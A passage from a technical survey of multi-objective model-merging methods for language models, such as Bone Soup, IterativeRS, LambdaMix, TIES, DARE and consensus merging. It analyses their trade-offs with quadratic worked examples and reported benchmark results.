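Under the quadratic model, Bone Soup's fronts should be better in the middle but fall short of the single-objective experts at the ends. The question-answering fronts show no such shortfall. When Xie and colleagues extrapolated from their two backbones to a single objective, the resulting models exceeded the single-objective experts on both rewards.

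If an expert has reached the maximum of its own reward, training on a blend cannot produce a higher score on that reward. The training curves suggest that the experts had not reached this maximum. With factuality as the only reward, the model's KL divergence from its starting point rose quickly and hit a limit that stopped training early. The blended runs at β = 0.6 and 0.8 were steadier and ended with higher factuality scores, even though factuality made up less of their reward. Xie and colleagues explain that a single reward model sometimes gives misleading signals, and the other rewards help to offset them.

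This is a practical advantage of blending, but it is unrelated to the shape of the Pareto set. The experiments therefore compare well-trained backbones with experts whose training stopped too soon, and part of Bone Soup's gain might disappear if the single-objective runs were tuned more carefully.

The final α step raises a similar concern. Xie and colleagues describe tuning α only for Bone Soup, and ran the other methods with the settings from their original papers. The step improved Bone Soup's front on helpfulness and harmlessness. Moving further from the starting model often raises the reward but also increases the KL divergence, which hypervolume does not measure. A rewarded soup could use the same step with the same starting model, so a fair test of blending would tune α for both methods or omit the step from both.

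Another experiment keeps the blended backbones but sets λ = μ. This did slightly better than a rewarded soup on two of the question-answering pairs, worse on factuality and completeness, and worse than the full method on all three. The quadratic example suggests that the poor result is mostly due to a loss of range. With β = 0.6, a user who asks for (1, 0) gets a model trained for (0.6, 0.4), so the whole sweep covers only preferences from 0.4 to 0.6. At equal preferences, λ = μ and λ = B⁻¹μ give the same merge. The experiment confirms that blended backbones need the matching coefficients, λ = B⁻¹μ.

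The exact blend seems to matter less than blending itself. Xie and colleagues tried eight other matrices for three objectives, each with one dominant reward per backbone. All eight ranked above the rewarded soup on every question-answering pair. Bone Soup with the selected β had the best average rank, 3.67 out of 12, but one alternative tied with β = 0.7 at 4.00, and four beat β = 0.8.

The short search was only a rough guide to the best β. It chose 0.6 for all three pairs of question-answering rewards, but after full training, 0.6 was best only for factuality and relevance. The best value was 0.7 for completeness and relevance, and 0.8 for factuality and completeness. Choosing the wrong β lowered hypervolume by at most 0.03, and every value beat the rewarded soup, so it is reasonable to skip the search to save compute.

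### Adding guidance while the model writes

In Merge and Guide, the base model that the guide steers is itself a Bone Soup merge. Besides the implicit guides described earlier, which score a token by its gain in log-probability, the method can use an explicit value model, which learns to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. For every possible next token s, it estimates the reward V(s) that choosing s would eventually lead to. The system picks the token with the highest value of

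π_base(s) × exp(γV(s)),

where π_base(s) is the base model's probability for the token and γ sets the strength of the guidance.

Xie and colleagues argue that guidance needs a base model already suited to the user, because a guide can only reweight options that are plausible under the base model. On summarisation, they guided three fixed models at a range of strengths. The results stayed in small clusters, while a base model that changed with μ covered a wide front. The table gives the hypervolumes from these later experiments.

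| Objectives | Rewarded soup | Bone Soup | With separate explicit guides | With merged explicit guide | With merged implicit guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | 6.05 | 6.87 | 7.18 | 7.04 | 7.17 |
| Helpful, humorous | 8.54 | 9.46 | 10.95 | 10.09 | 9.65 |
| Faithful, good summaries | 2.05 | 2.56 | 2.58 | 2.50 | 2.72 |

The best guided version improves on Bone Soup by 4% to 16%. For helpfulness and harmlessness, that is less than Bone Soup's improvement over a rewarded soup. The choice of guide also matters, since the merged explicit guide makes the summaries slightly worse than no guidance.

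Guidance reduces the compute savings that make merging attractive, because it runs extra networks at every token. A merged explicit guide adds one network, and a merged implicit guide adds two, the merged expert and the reference model. Implicit guides can reuse the backbones, whereas each explicit guide took an average of 22 GPU hours to train. A wider search over possible continuations raised the summarisation hypervolume from 2.68 to 2.93, but nearly doubled generation time and slightly lowered controllability.

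With GPT-4 as the judge, the guided model also had a better front than the rewarded soup on both assistant pairs. This makes it less likely that guidance merely exploits the reward models. But the GPT-4 evaluation did not compare guidance with Bone Soup alone, and the hypervolume comparison did not include an ordinary rewarded soup with the same guides. The results show that the full system works well, but not how much the blended backbones contribute once a guide is present.

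### Merging repeatedly during training

The experts in a rewarded soup drift apart throughout training and are averaged once, at the end. IterativeRS, introduced in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (Ghari, Sciabola and Wang, 2025), instead merges the experts every m steps and restarts all of them from the merged model.

The two familiar approaches are the extremes of this scheme. If m equals the total number of steps, the experts merge only at the end, as in a rewarded soup. If m = 1, each expert takes one gradient step from the same point θ, and averaging the results with weights μ gives

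θ − η Σμᵢ∇Lᵢ(θ),

where η is the learning rate and Lᵢ is the loss for objective i. This is exactly one step of training on the weighted reward.

In the quadratic example, consider a user who weights the rewards equally, with a learning rate of 0.05 and training that continues until the merged model settles. Merging after every step reaches the optimum. Merging every 4 steps leaves a loss of 0.07, every 10 steps leaves 0.38, and merging once at the end leaves 0.90. With longer intervals, each expert gets closer to its own peak before the merge, so the average reflects where the peaks are but loses information about how steep the rewards are.

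Ghari and colleagues prove a convergence bound for smooth, strongly convex losses with bounded gradients and a learning rate that shrinks over time. When every objective takes part in each round, the error from infrequent merging grows with (m − 1)², where m is the number of steps between merges, and falls as the total number of steps increases. For a fixed m, enough training brings the merged model to the optimum. A rewarded soup merges only once, at the end of training, so m grows with the total number of steps and the bound gives no such guarantee.

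Their experiments used three equally weighted objectives in each of three tasks. The figures are average rewards, and for molecules and DNA they cover only each method's Pareto-optimal samples.

| Task | Merging interval | Combined reward | Rewarded soup | IterativeRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small molecules | 4 of 100 steps | 1.291 | 1.306 | 1.402 |
| DNA sequences | 8 of 200 steps | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.593 |
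| Reddit summaries | 40 of 160 steps | 0.453 | 0.473 | 0.485 |

IterativeRS has the highest average on all three tasks. On the molecule task, its improvement came with less even performance across the three properties. For summaries, both the rewarded soup and IterativeRS used the best of seven sets of merging coefficients, so this selection favored neither.

The quadratic model predicts an improvement over the rewarded soup, but not over training on the combined reward. Ghari and colleagues' combined-reward baseline may have been some way from its optimum, because the runs were short and the baseline differs from the version in their theory. They suggest that training on one reward at a time helps a model learn skills specific to each reward.

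IterativeRS uses the preference weights μ in every merge during training, so it needs a new run for each new μ. This is a serious drawback when users have different preferences. A developer could remerge the experts from the final round with other coefficients, but those experts would have trained separately for only m steps and would probably offer a narrow range of trade-offs.

### Training the endpoints together

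Another approach is to train the endpoints so that the models between them also perform well. *Pareto Manifold Learning* (Dimitriadis, Frossard and Fleuret, 2022) keeps one set of parameters per objective and updates all the sets together. At each step, it draws random preference weights, merges the sets using those weights as λ, computes the merged network's weighted loss and passes the gradient back to every endpoint. Endpoints with larger coefficients get a larger share of the update. The method can also train for controllability directly, through an optional penalty that applies whenever a higher weight on an objective leads to a higher loss on it.

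For quadratic rewards, this procedure turns out to be closely related to Bone Soup. Suppose there are two objectives, and let w be the weight on the second, drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The slope of the user's value at the merged point depends on w through a polynomial of degree 2 at most, because the curvature and the position each change linearly with w. At the end of training, the average update to each endpoint is zero, so this polynomial must average to zero when multiplied by 1 − w and also when multiplied by w. Only multiples of

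w² − w + 1/6

satisfy both conditions. They are zero at w = 0.21 and w = 0.79, and where the slope is zero the merge is optimal.

The jointly trained line therefore passes through the exact optima for those two preferences. Bone Soup with β = 0.79 produces the same line, and the same merged model as joint training at each μ. In the worked example, the endpoints are (1, 0.27) and (3, −1.18), and neither is the best model for its own objective. Joint training minimises the average loss over all w, so β = 0.79 is the best blend for two quadratic rewards when preferences are evenly spread.

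If most users have balanced preferences, a smaller β is better. Dimitriadis and colleagues sometimes drew weights mainly from the middle of the range. For two tasks on CityScapes, a dataset of street scenes, their sampling distribution corresponds to β = 0.63.

This calculation leaves out an advantage that joint training has in real networks. If performance drops somewhere between the endpoints, joint training can correct the drop as it happens, whereas with Bone Soup the drop shows up only after the backbones are finished. Dimitriadis and colleagues even started their endpoints from independent random parameters, a setting in which separately trained models usually merge badly.

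They also prove that a straight line is flexible enough in principle. For any finite set of continuous functions, some sufficiently large network has two parameter settings such that points on the line between them approximate every function in the set. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find those settings.

The experiments used small image and tabular models. On CityScapes, joint training scored 70.35 on segmentation, against 70.96 for a model trained on that task alone and 70.12 for one trained on the average of both losses. Its depth error was 0.0141, which matched the depth specialist and was lower than the averaged-loss model's 0.0192. The joint-training figures are the best found along the line, so the comparison is tilted in its favour over methods that produce a single model.

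A more recent version for language models gives stronger evidence. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) introduces LambdaMix, which trains one low-rank adapter per objective on a frozen base model. Each training step uses the same preference weights to mix the adapters that generate responses and to weight the rewards for those responses. Training starts with equal weights and gradually covers a wider range. The method multiplies each adapter's two low-rank matrices together before adding the adapters, so the merge contains no cross terms.

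Karouzos and Aletras tested four models with 4 to 27 billion parameters on helpfulness and harmlessness, and on mathematics problems with formatting instructions. On both tasks, LambdaMix had a higher hypervolume than every merging method they tried, including linear interpolation between separately trained adapters. A system that routes between experts did better on helpfulness and harmlessness for one of the four models, Olmo 3 7B.

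On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix's equal mixture scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness, compared with 5.04 and 7.75 for the better of two models trained specifically for equal weights. Here too, the specialists may not have reached their best possible performance, because the equal mixture was more helpful than any model trained on helpfulness alone. Training LambdaMix took fewer generated responses than training all five specialists, but a single specialist may have had less training than the shared adapters.

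Karouzos and Aletras isolated the effect of joint training by keeping the model, architecture and initialisation the same and varying only the adapter mixture, only the reward weights, or both together. Varying both gave the highest hypervolume and the widest range of scores. This result supports training the mixtures that users will receive, and it does not depend on how well the separate experts were tuned.

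LambdaMix also rescales each reward within every group of responses to the same prompt, so that a reward with a larger scale does not dominate. This raised hypervolume from 0.848 to 0.874 on Qwen3.5-9B. But the rescaling varies between groups, so a weight of 0.5 no longer corresponds to a fixed weighted sum of the original rewards.

Joint training and blended backbones both require the developer to choose the objectives in advance. Adding humour to a rewarded soup for helpfulness and harmlessness requires training one new expert. In Bone Soup, a third objective changes the blend for every backbone, and in LambdaMix the existing adapters have never trained in a mixture that includes that objective.

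## Does removing conflicting parameter updates restore the compromise?

Blended rewards and joint training both require new training runs. Another group of methods, designed for multi-task merging, instead edits the finished experts' task vectors before adding them together. But in a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, the updates on which the experts disagree may control the balance.

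### How updates interfere

*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways averaging loses useful information. Two experts may change the same parameter in opposite directions, so their updates partly cancel. Or one expert may need a large change to a parameter that the other changes only slightly and to no benefit, so averaging roughly halves the useful change.

In their 2023 experiments across eleven language tasks, resetting all but the largest 20% of each expert's updates to zero barely changed performance, so most updates did little. Even with two experts, some of the remaining large updates had opposite signs, and such conflicts became more common as the number of experts grew. Reversing the signs of the largest 20–30% of updates steadily destroyed performance, while reversing those of the smallest 70–80% had little effect.

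### TIES, DARE and CABS

TIES merges task vectors in three steps. It keeps the largest updates in each vector and sets the rest to zero. For each parameter, it then adds up the remaining updates and takes the sign of the total, which Yadav and colleagues call electing a sign. Finally, it averages only the nonzero updates with that sign. The developer multiplies the result by a scaling factor and adds it to the starting model.

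DARE, which Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Language Models are Super Mario*, sets each parameter update to zero with probability p and divides the remaining updates by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, about a tenth of the updates remain, each ten times as large. Any merging method, including TIES, can then combine the resulting vectors.

*CABS* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2025) prevents the task vectors from overlapping. It prunes one expert's vector, then prunes the second expert's vector using only the parameters that the first left free. It keeps the n largest updates in each block of m consecutive parameters, so that they don't cluster in a few parts of the network.

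The table shows these methods applied to two experts with six parameters each. TIES keeps the largest three updates in each vector, DARE uses p = 0.5 and averages the results, and CABS keeps one update in each block of three. The scaling factor for TIES and both coefficients for CABS are 1.

| Update to parameter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness expert | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
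| Harmlessness expert | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Plain average | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| TIES | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| DARE, one random draw | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| CABS, helpfulness first | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| CABS, harmlessness first | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

TIES restores the large updates to parameters 3 and 4 that plain averaging diluted. On parameter 2, where the experts' updates conflict, it keeps the helpfulness expert's full update and discards the harmlessness expert's. With CABS, the sign of parameter 2 depends on which expert the developer prunes first.

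DARE removes updates at random, so it doesn't resolve disagreements between the experts. Averaged over many random draws, its merged update equals the plain average, so its results scatter around the same point on the line between the experts. With the quadratic rewards, this scatter can only lower the expected score, because those rewards curve downward everywhere. In a large network, much of the scatter cancels out because each layer adds up thousands of products. Yu and colleagues could remove 90% or even 99% of the updates from supervised fine-tuning with little loss. Those updates were mostly smaller than 0.002, and the method failed when further pre-training had produced updates of around 0.03.

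The argument for CABS is that vectors with no parameters in common are orthogonal, so a developer can scale one without directly changing the other's contribution. But parameters in a network interact, so two experts can interfere even when they change different parameters. Yang, Qi and colleagues acknowledge that orthogonality doesn't guarantee separate functions, and that overlapping updates sometimes agree and help. CABS also doesn't reproduce both experts exactly at the extremes, as a linear merge does. A user who cares only about the second objective gets its expert without the updates that overlapped with the first expert's.

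### Sign election on the quadratic example

The two-parameter example has experts at (1, 1) and (3, −1). TIES also needs a starting model, which can be (0, 0), so the task vectors equal the experts' positions. The calculation omits trimming, which makes no sense with two parameters.

The experts agree on the sign of x, and averaging gives x = 2. Their updates to y are 1 and −1, so the vote on its sign is tied, and the result depends on how the developer breaks the tie.

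| Model at equal preferences | Parameters (x, y) | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Sign election, y positive | (2, 1) | −9 |
| Plain average | (2, 0) | −3.5 |
| Sign election, y negative | (2, −1) | −3 |
| Optimum | (2, −0.6) | −2.6 |

Sign election can therefore do better than the plain average or much worse. Even when it picks the correct sign, it gives y = −1, which overshoots because the best y lies between the experts' values. Tuning the scaling factor as well raises the value from −3 to −2.85, about the same as the best linear merge.

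A natural way to serve different users is to weight the votes and the average by μ. The merge then has y = 1 when w, the weight on objective 2, is below 0.5, and y = −1 when w is above 0.5. The x coordinate is correct for every user, so the loss again comes entirely from y. The loss is 64w²/(1 + 3w) for w < 0.5 and 4(1 − w)²/(1 + 3w) for w > 0.5.

| Weight on objective 2 | Loss of λ = μ | Loss of weighted election |
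|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.94 | 4.65 |
| Just below 0.5 | 0.90 | 6.40 |
| Just above 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Election helps every user who favours objective 2 and hurts every user who favours objective 1. Objective 2 is steeper in y, so the best y is close to −1 for anyone who gives it much weight. Election does not account for this difference in steepness because it depends only on the size of the updates, which is the same for both experts. Over the 11 usual preference vectors, the average loss is at least 0.96, twice that of the plain merge.

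A small change in preferences can also produce a very different model. As w passes 0.5, reward 1 drops from −1 to −5 and reward 2 jumps from −17 to −1. No choice of μ gives anything in between, whereas the plain merge at equal preferences scores −2 and −5.

Whether two updates conflict also depends on the starting model. If training had started at (0, −2) and reached the same experts, the task vectors would be (1, 3) and (3, 1). Their signs agree in both coordinates, so sign election would change nothing. From (2, 0), the vectors would be (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and weighted election would give every user one of the two experts unchanged. The best compromise is the same in all three cases; for equal preferences, it is (2, −0.6).

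Suppose that raising one of an assistant's parameters makes refusals more likely. The helpfulness expert has a lower value for this parameter than the base model, and the harmlessness expert has a higher one. A moderately cautious assistant needs a value in the middle, which sign election can't produce. Sign election makes more sense in multi-task merging. If a parameter matters to mathematics and translation training changed it only incidentally, discarding the translation update does little harm.

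### What the edits achieve in multi-task merging

In 2023, Yadav and colleagues merged small adapters for eleven tasks. TIES scored 66.4 on average, plain averaging 58.0, and a model trained on all the tasks together 73.1. Replacing the signs TIES elected with those from the jointly trained model raised the merge's score to 72.0. These signs can therefore recover most of the lost performance, but getting them for every μ would require first training a model for every μ, which merging is supposed to avoid.

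Plain averaging is also a weak baseline, because it shrinks the updates. Task arithmetic adds the task vectors and multiplies the sum by one tuned factor, without removing conflicts. It scored 63.9 on the eleven tasks, so rescaling alone accounts for 5.9 of the 8.4 points that TIES gained over plain averaging. When Yadav and colleagues merged only two tasks, TIES and task arithmetic both kept nearly all of the experts' performance, while plain averaging lost about 10%. Rewarded soups usually combine two or three experts, and with so few, sign election has little to fix even in multi-task merging.

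CABS also brings only modest improvements. With models based on Mistral 7B, it averaged 76.50 across six benchmarks, compared with 76.02 for the best earlier method.

*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025), a larger test, gives more reason for doubt. It covers four model families, with twelve fine-tuned models for each base model and sixteen benchmarks. Only task arithmetic reliably outperformed both the base model and every model in the merge. TIES and several subspace methods gave no such gain, and they reduced performance when poorly tuned.

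### Merging for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides the evidence closest to this report's problem. It compares merging with training one model on mixed data, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Yang, Jin and colleagues used DPO to train five experts from each model. Three learned helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness alone. The other two learned helpfulness with either honesty or harmlessness, so they already contained a compromise, like the backbones in Bone Soup.

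The objectives did conflict. On Mistral, training for honesty lowered the harmlessness score by 5.2%, and training for harmlessness lowered honesty by 5.1%. Training for helpfulness improved all three qualities on Llama-3 but lowered honesty on Mistral by 2.5%.

The merging method RESM extends an earlier one, TSVM. Both treat each layer's update as a matrix and use singular value decomposition to split it into components. Each component has an input direction, an output direction and a singular value that gives its strength. RESM then works layer by layer.

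1. It subtracts the starting model's weights from each expert's weights to get that expert's update matrix.
2. In each row of the matrix, it finds the entries whose size is more than three standard deviations above the row's average. It adds up the sizes of these outliers for each expert and divides by the total across experts. If two experts have outlier totals of 3 and 1, their weights for that layer are 0.75 and 0.25.
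3. It calculates the share Ω of entries smaller than 0.1 and keeps a fraction 0.2 + 0.6Ω of the components.
4. It decomposes each update and replaces the experts' directions with the closest set of mutually perpendicular ones, so that components from different experts overlap less.
5. It multiplies each expert's singular values by its weight from step 2, adds up the components it has kept and adds the result to the starting model.

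Yang, Jin and colleagues write in their appendix that step 2 gives less weight to experts with larger outliers, but their formula gives those experts more. Step 3 may adapt less than intended. If the updates are as small as those Yu and colleagues found after supervised fine-tuning, nearly every entry is below 0.1 and the rule keeps about 80% of the components in every layer. Neither step uses μ, so RESM produces a single model.

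The study's main measure is the average percentage gain over the starting model on the three qualities.

| Method | Gain on Llama-3 | Gain on Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Best data mixture | 10.16% | 1.53% |
| Rewarded soup | 9.60% | −0.16% |
| Task arithmetic | 2.83% | 0.60% |
| TIES | 0.49% | 0.99% |
| DARE | 6.16% | 0.56% |
| TSVM | 13.00% | 2.45% |
| RESM | 14.97% | 3.36% |

RESM has the highest gain on both models. The simpler edits, TIES and DARE, have no consistent advantage over a rewarded soup, doing worse on Llama-3 and slightly better on Mistral. The best data mixture, which filters out training data where the objectives conflict, beats the soup on both models. TIES also varied widely between models in a second set of experiments, where the experts came from successive stages of training. It gained 12.31% on Llama-3 and lost 1.43% on Mistral.

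Most of RESM's gain on Llama-3 comes from OR-Bench, one of the two tests averaged into the harmlessness score. OR-Bench measures how often the model avoids refusing harmless requests that look dangerous, and the other test, Salad-Bench, measures how often it responds safely. RESM raised the OR-Bench score from 27 to 69, while the Salad-Bench score fell from 91.2 to 89.9. The merged model is not safer, but it refuses far fewer harmless requests, which many users would call a gain in helpfulness.

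The best data mixture scored 50 on OR-Bench and 92.1 on Salad-Bench. It offers a different compromise from RESM, so a school might reasonably prefer the mixture while a pharmacist might prefer RESM. The average gain doesn't show whether one method has a better Pareto front. On Mistral, RESM raised the safety score from 78.1 to 84.3 and the score for avoiding needless refusals from 74.7 to 80.3, with a small loss of honesty.

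RESM's lead over TSVM is also uncertain. On Llama-3, nearly two-thirds of it comes from the honesty score, which was 58.2% for RESM and 56.2% for TSVM. That test has 500 questions, so the difference is ten answers.

The study supports merging as an alternative to data mixing when a developer wants one balanced model. Testing whether RESM restores intermediate trade-offs would require adding μ to the weights in step 2 and comparing the resulting range with those of a soup and of retrained models.

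### Supervised training versus reinforcement learning

How much performance is lost in merging may depend on how the experts were trained. In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared experts trained to imitate example answers with experts trained by reinforcement learning. They used Llama-3.1-8B and five automatically checked tasks (mathematics, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking), merged the experts in pairs, and measured how much of its original score each expert kept on its own task.

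| Merging method | Average loss after supervised training | Average loss after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 22% | 17% |
| Task arithmetic | 18% | 8.3% |
| TIES | 19% | 7.1% |
| DARE with TIES | 19% | 7.1% |

The performance losses from merging experts trained with supervised learning are probably understated. Ren and colleagues report an average of 61.5 for the unmerged experts, but the experts' five scores average 65.1. If 65.1 is correct, TIES loses about 23% and plain averaging about 26%, which makes the advantage of reinforcement learning larger.

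For the reinforcement-trained experts, TIES loses less than half as much as plain averaging. Task arithmetic achieves most of this improvement without removing any conflicts. It used a coefficient of 0.7 for each task vector, for a total of 1.4, whereas averaging uses 0.5 for each. As in the 2023 experiments, the size of the merged update matters more than sign election.

The puzzle task also dominates the averages. The reinforcement-trained experts' score on it fell by 24% with TIES and 56% with plain averaging. On the other four tasks, they lost only 1.9% and 4.8%, while the supervised experts lost 10.7% and 12.7%.

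Ren and colleagues attribute the difference partly to reinforcement learning's smaller updates. On mathematics, the total size of the update was 6.50 after supervised training and 0.78 after reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the model's own correct answers gave 2.36, which suggests that much of the reduction comes from training on text that was already likely under the model. Reinforcement learning updates also shrink as training succeeds, because each update scales with how far an answer's reward is from the average, and that gap is small once nearly all answers are correct.

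Size isn't the whole explanation, though, because random changes as large as those from merging barely affected either type of expert. But moving a supervised expert towards its merge reduced its score, while a reinforcement-trained expert stayed stable. The largest updates of the reinforcement-trained experts also had fewer sign conflicts.

The comparison is confounded because Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on mathematics, code and instruction following before reinforcement learning. The experts therefore shared these skills from the start, and a merge could keep them even if it lost much of what each expert learned later. The largest loss was on puzzles, which this fine-tuning didn't cover. Rewarded soups usually have a similar advantage from shared fine-tuning.

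### When reinforcement-trained models merge badly

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They merged publicly available models, mostly pairs that different groups had trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning, and compared each merged model's score with its parents' average. On the MATH benchmark, for three pairs of 7B models, TIES scored 12 to 21 points below the parents' average and plain averaging scored 12 to 18 points below it.

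The TIES merges scored between 55 and 63 on MATH, below the 71.5 scored by the model from which their parents started. Averaging can dilute what each parent learned, but dilution alone should bring the merge back towards the starting model's score, not below it. In these cases, combining the updates harmed performance, and Hypothesis 1 of Rame and colleagues fails.

Sign conflicts don't explain much of this loss. In the pairs of 1.5B mathematics models, training had moved between 0.6% and 7% of all parameters in opposite directions. Even the pair with the fewest conflicts lost 5 points on MATH with TIES and 11 with plain averaging. When Wu and colleagues merged a mathematics model with a coding model, only 1.9% of parameters were in conflict. Both parents had scored above 32 on a coding benchmark, but the merged model scored 16.5 with TIES and 15.2 with plain averaging.

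Wu and colleagues propose that independent training runs find separate, fragile shortcuts. Reinforcement learning left most parameters unchanged in nearly all the models they examined, and the updates of two models were almost perpendicular. Ren and colleagues use similar evidence to explain why merging works, since perpendicular updates should interfere less. Nikolich and colleagues merged nearly perpendicular updates without trouble, which suggests that the angle alone doesn't determine whether merging works.

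Wu and colleagues propose SAR-Merging as a remedy, which uses information that TIES lacks. Where two updates conflict, it keeps the one to which its model's predictions are more sensitive, as estimated from squared gradients. This reduced the drop in MATH scores for the 7B pairs to between 5.5 and 10.3 points, but all three merges still scored below the starting model.

Sensitivity estimates curvature, so in the quadratic example the rule keeps the better of the two conflicting updates in y, the steeper reward's −1, and adds the two updates in x. With a scaling factor of 0.5, the merge is (2, −0.5), which scores −2.625 at equal preferences, close to the optimum of −2.6. But the rule keeps the same update in y whatever the user's preferences. Weighting the sensitivities by μ would only bring back a jump between the two updates, at w = 0.2 instead of 0.5.

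The evidence that supervised models merge better is weaker than it first appears. The 7B supervised pair gained 12.6 points on MATH with TIES, but one parent had dropped to 45.5, far below the starting model. The merged model scored 71.1, so the gain came mostly from undoing the damage to that parent. The 1.5B supervised pair lost 6.9 points. Some scores may also reflect answer format more than ability, since the coding model scored 57.3% on MATH but only 4.8% on GSM8K, a much easier set of school math problems.

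The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Ren and colleagues trained both kinds of expert themselves, using the same base model and tasks, so their study is the better test of the training method. Wu and colleagues acknowledge having trouble finding matching pairs of supervised and reinforcement-trained models. Their results show that reinforcement learning doesn't make models safe to merge when different groups trained them with different data and algorithms, even from the same starting model. A developer who trains every expert in a rewarded soup is closer to Ren and colleagues' situation.

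Both studies measure how well a single merged model keeps its parents' skills, not whether merging offers a good range of trade-offs. In most of Wu and colleagues' pairs, the parents have the same objective, so there is no trade-off to make.

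## Can pruning keep the parameters that several objectives need?

Sign election can delete the parameter that sets the balance between two objectives. An alternative is to prune parameters according to how much each matters to more than one objective. Consensus merging and PCB-Merging do this for multi-task merging, and the pruning stage of RecSoup (Jia and colleagues) does it for trade-offs.

A small example with two experts and four parameters shows how the rules differ:

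τ₁ = (2, 1, 0.5, 0.1)

τ₂ = (1, −2, 0, 3)

The experts move parameter 1 in the same direction and parameter 2 in opposite directions. Only expert 1 changes parameter 3, and nearly all the change to parameter 4 comes from expert 2.

### Consensus merging

Consensus merging comes from Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*. It adds up all the task vectors and then checks which tasks have a claim on each parameter. Task t claims a parameter if

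|τ_t| ≥ s_t × |sum of the other experts' updates|.

With s_t = 1, a task claims a parameter when its expert's update is at least as close to the summed update as to zero. Wang and colleagues choose s_t between 0.2 and 0.6 on validation data, and smaller values let a task claim more parameters. The merge keeps the summed update for parameters that at least k tasks claim, usually with k = 2, and sets the update to zero for the rest. Wang and colleagues call a parameter "selfish" if only one task claims it and "catastrophic" if none does.

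In the example with s = 0.4, parameters 1 and 2 count as important for both tasks, and each of the others for only one, so the merged update is (3, −1, 0, 0) before scaling. With two experts, the rule keeps a parameter whenever the sizes of its two updates differ by no more than a factor of 1/s, which is 2.5 here. Signs don't matter, so it keeps parameter 2 even though the updates there conflict. But it also deletes expert 2's largest update, which makes up 64% of the squared length of τ₂, so a user who cares only about objective 2 can no longer get that expert.

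With more experts, whether tasks claim a parameter can be a poor guide to whether their experts agree on it. If eight experts all raise a parameter by 1, the other seven updates add up to 7 for each task, so no task claims the parameter even at s = 0.2. If four experts raise it by 1 and four lower it by 1, all eight tasks claim it, although the summed update is zero.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether merging fails because experts overwrite one another's parameters. They trained eight image-classification experts, each allowed to change only its own random eighth of the parameters. The merged model kept 76.6% of the experts' accuracy, compared with 77.0% when the experts were trained normally. Separating the updates did not stop the interference, which counts against the argument in CABS for non-overlapping updates.

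In experiments from 2024, deleting parameters raised the average accuracy of a T5-large merge on eleven language tasks from 63.6% to 67.5%. The experiments also included a version for image tasks that deleted only the parameters not selected for any task.

| Average accuracy (%), small image model | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 70.8 | 65.4 | 60.6 |
| Without parameters that no task claims | 73.8 | 69.0 | 64.5 |
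| Also without parameters that one task claims | 75.0 | 70.4 | 65.4 |

At least 70% of the gain comes from deleting parameters that no task claims. With two experts and s below 1, there are no such parameters, because the expert with the larger update to a parameter always claims it. A soup for helpfulness and harmlessness would therefore miss most of the gain. Deleting parameters that only one task claims is also riskier. It worsened merges of one kind of small adapter and slightly lowered the accuracy of TIES merges on eight image tasks.

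Results on newer language models are mixed. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) merged experts in mathematics, code, safety, instruction following and multilingual understanding, using eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. On average, consensus merging kept 87.6% of the experts' performance and task arithmetic 87.2%. Consensus merging did better than task arithmetic on five models and worse on three, and it needed 35 tuning runs instead of 10. The best method, Localize-and-Stitch, kept 89.7%. It finds the parameters that matter most to each expert, whether or not another expert needs them.

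*Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough* (2026) still uses a consensus mask, which keeps an update only if the masks of at least k tasks include it. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) does nearly the opposite for models trained by reinforcement learning. It averages the updates to parameters that changed in several agents but keeps the full update where a parameter changed in only one, because averaging would dilute it.

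### PCB-Merging

PCB-Merging, from Du, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Competition Balancing for Model Merging*, gives every parameter of every expert a score with two factors:

within-task score = softmax(N × norm(τᵢ²))

between-task score = Σⱼ softmax(norm(τᵢτⱼ)).

N is the number of experts, "norm" is a normalisation step, and the products are taken parameter by parameter. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1, with larger numbers getting larger shares. The method multiplies the two scores and keeps the highest-scoring 20% of each expert's updates, or 10% for large language models. It then averages the kept updates, weighted by their scores. If only one expert's update is kept for a parameter, the merge uses that update in full.

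Conflict lowers the between-task score because τᵢτⱼ is negative when two updates have opposite signs. In the example, the products are 2, −2, 0 and 0.3, so this factor is highest for parameter 1 and lowest for parameter 2.

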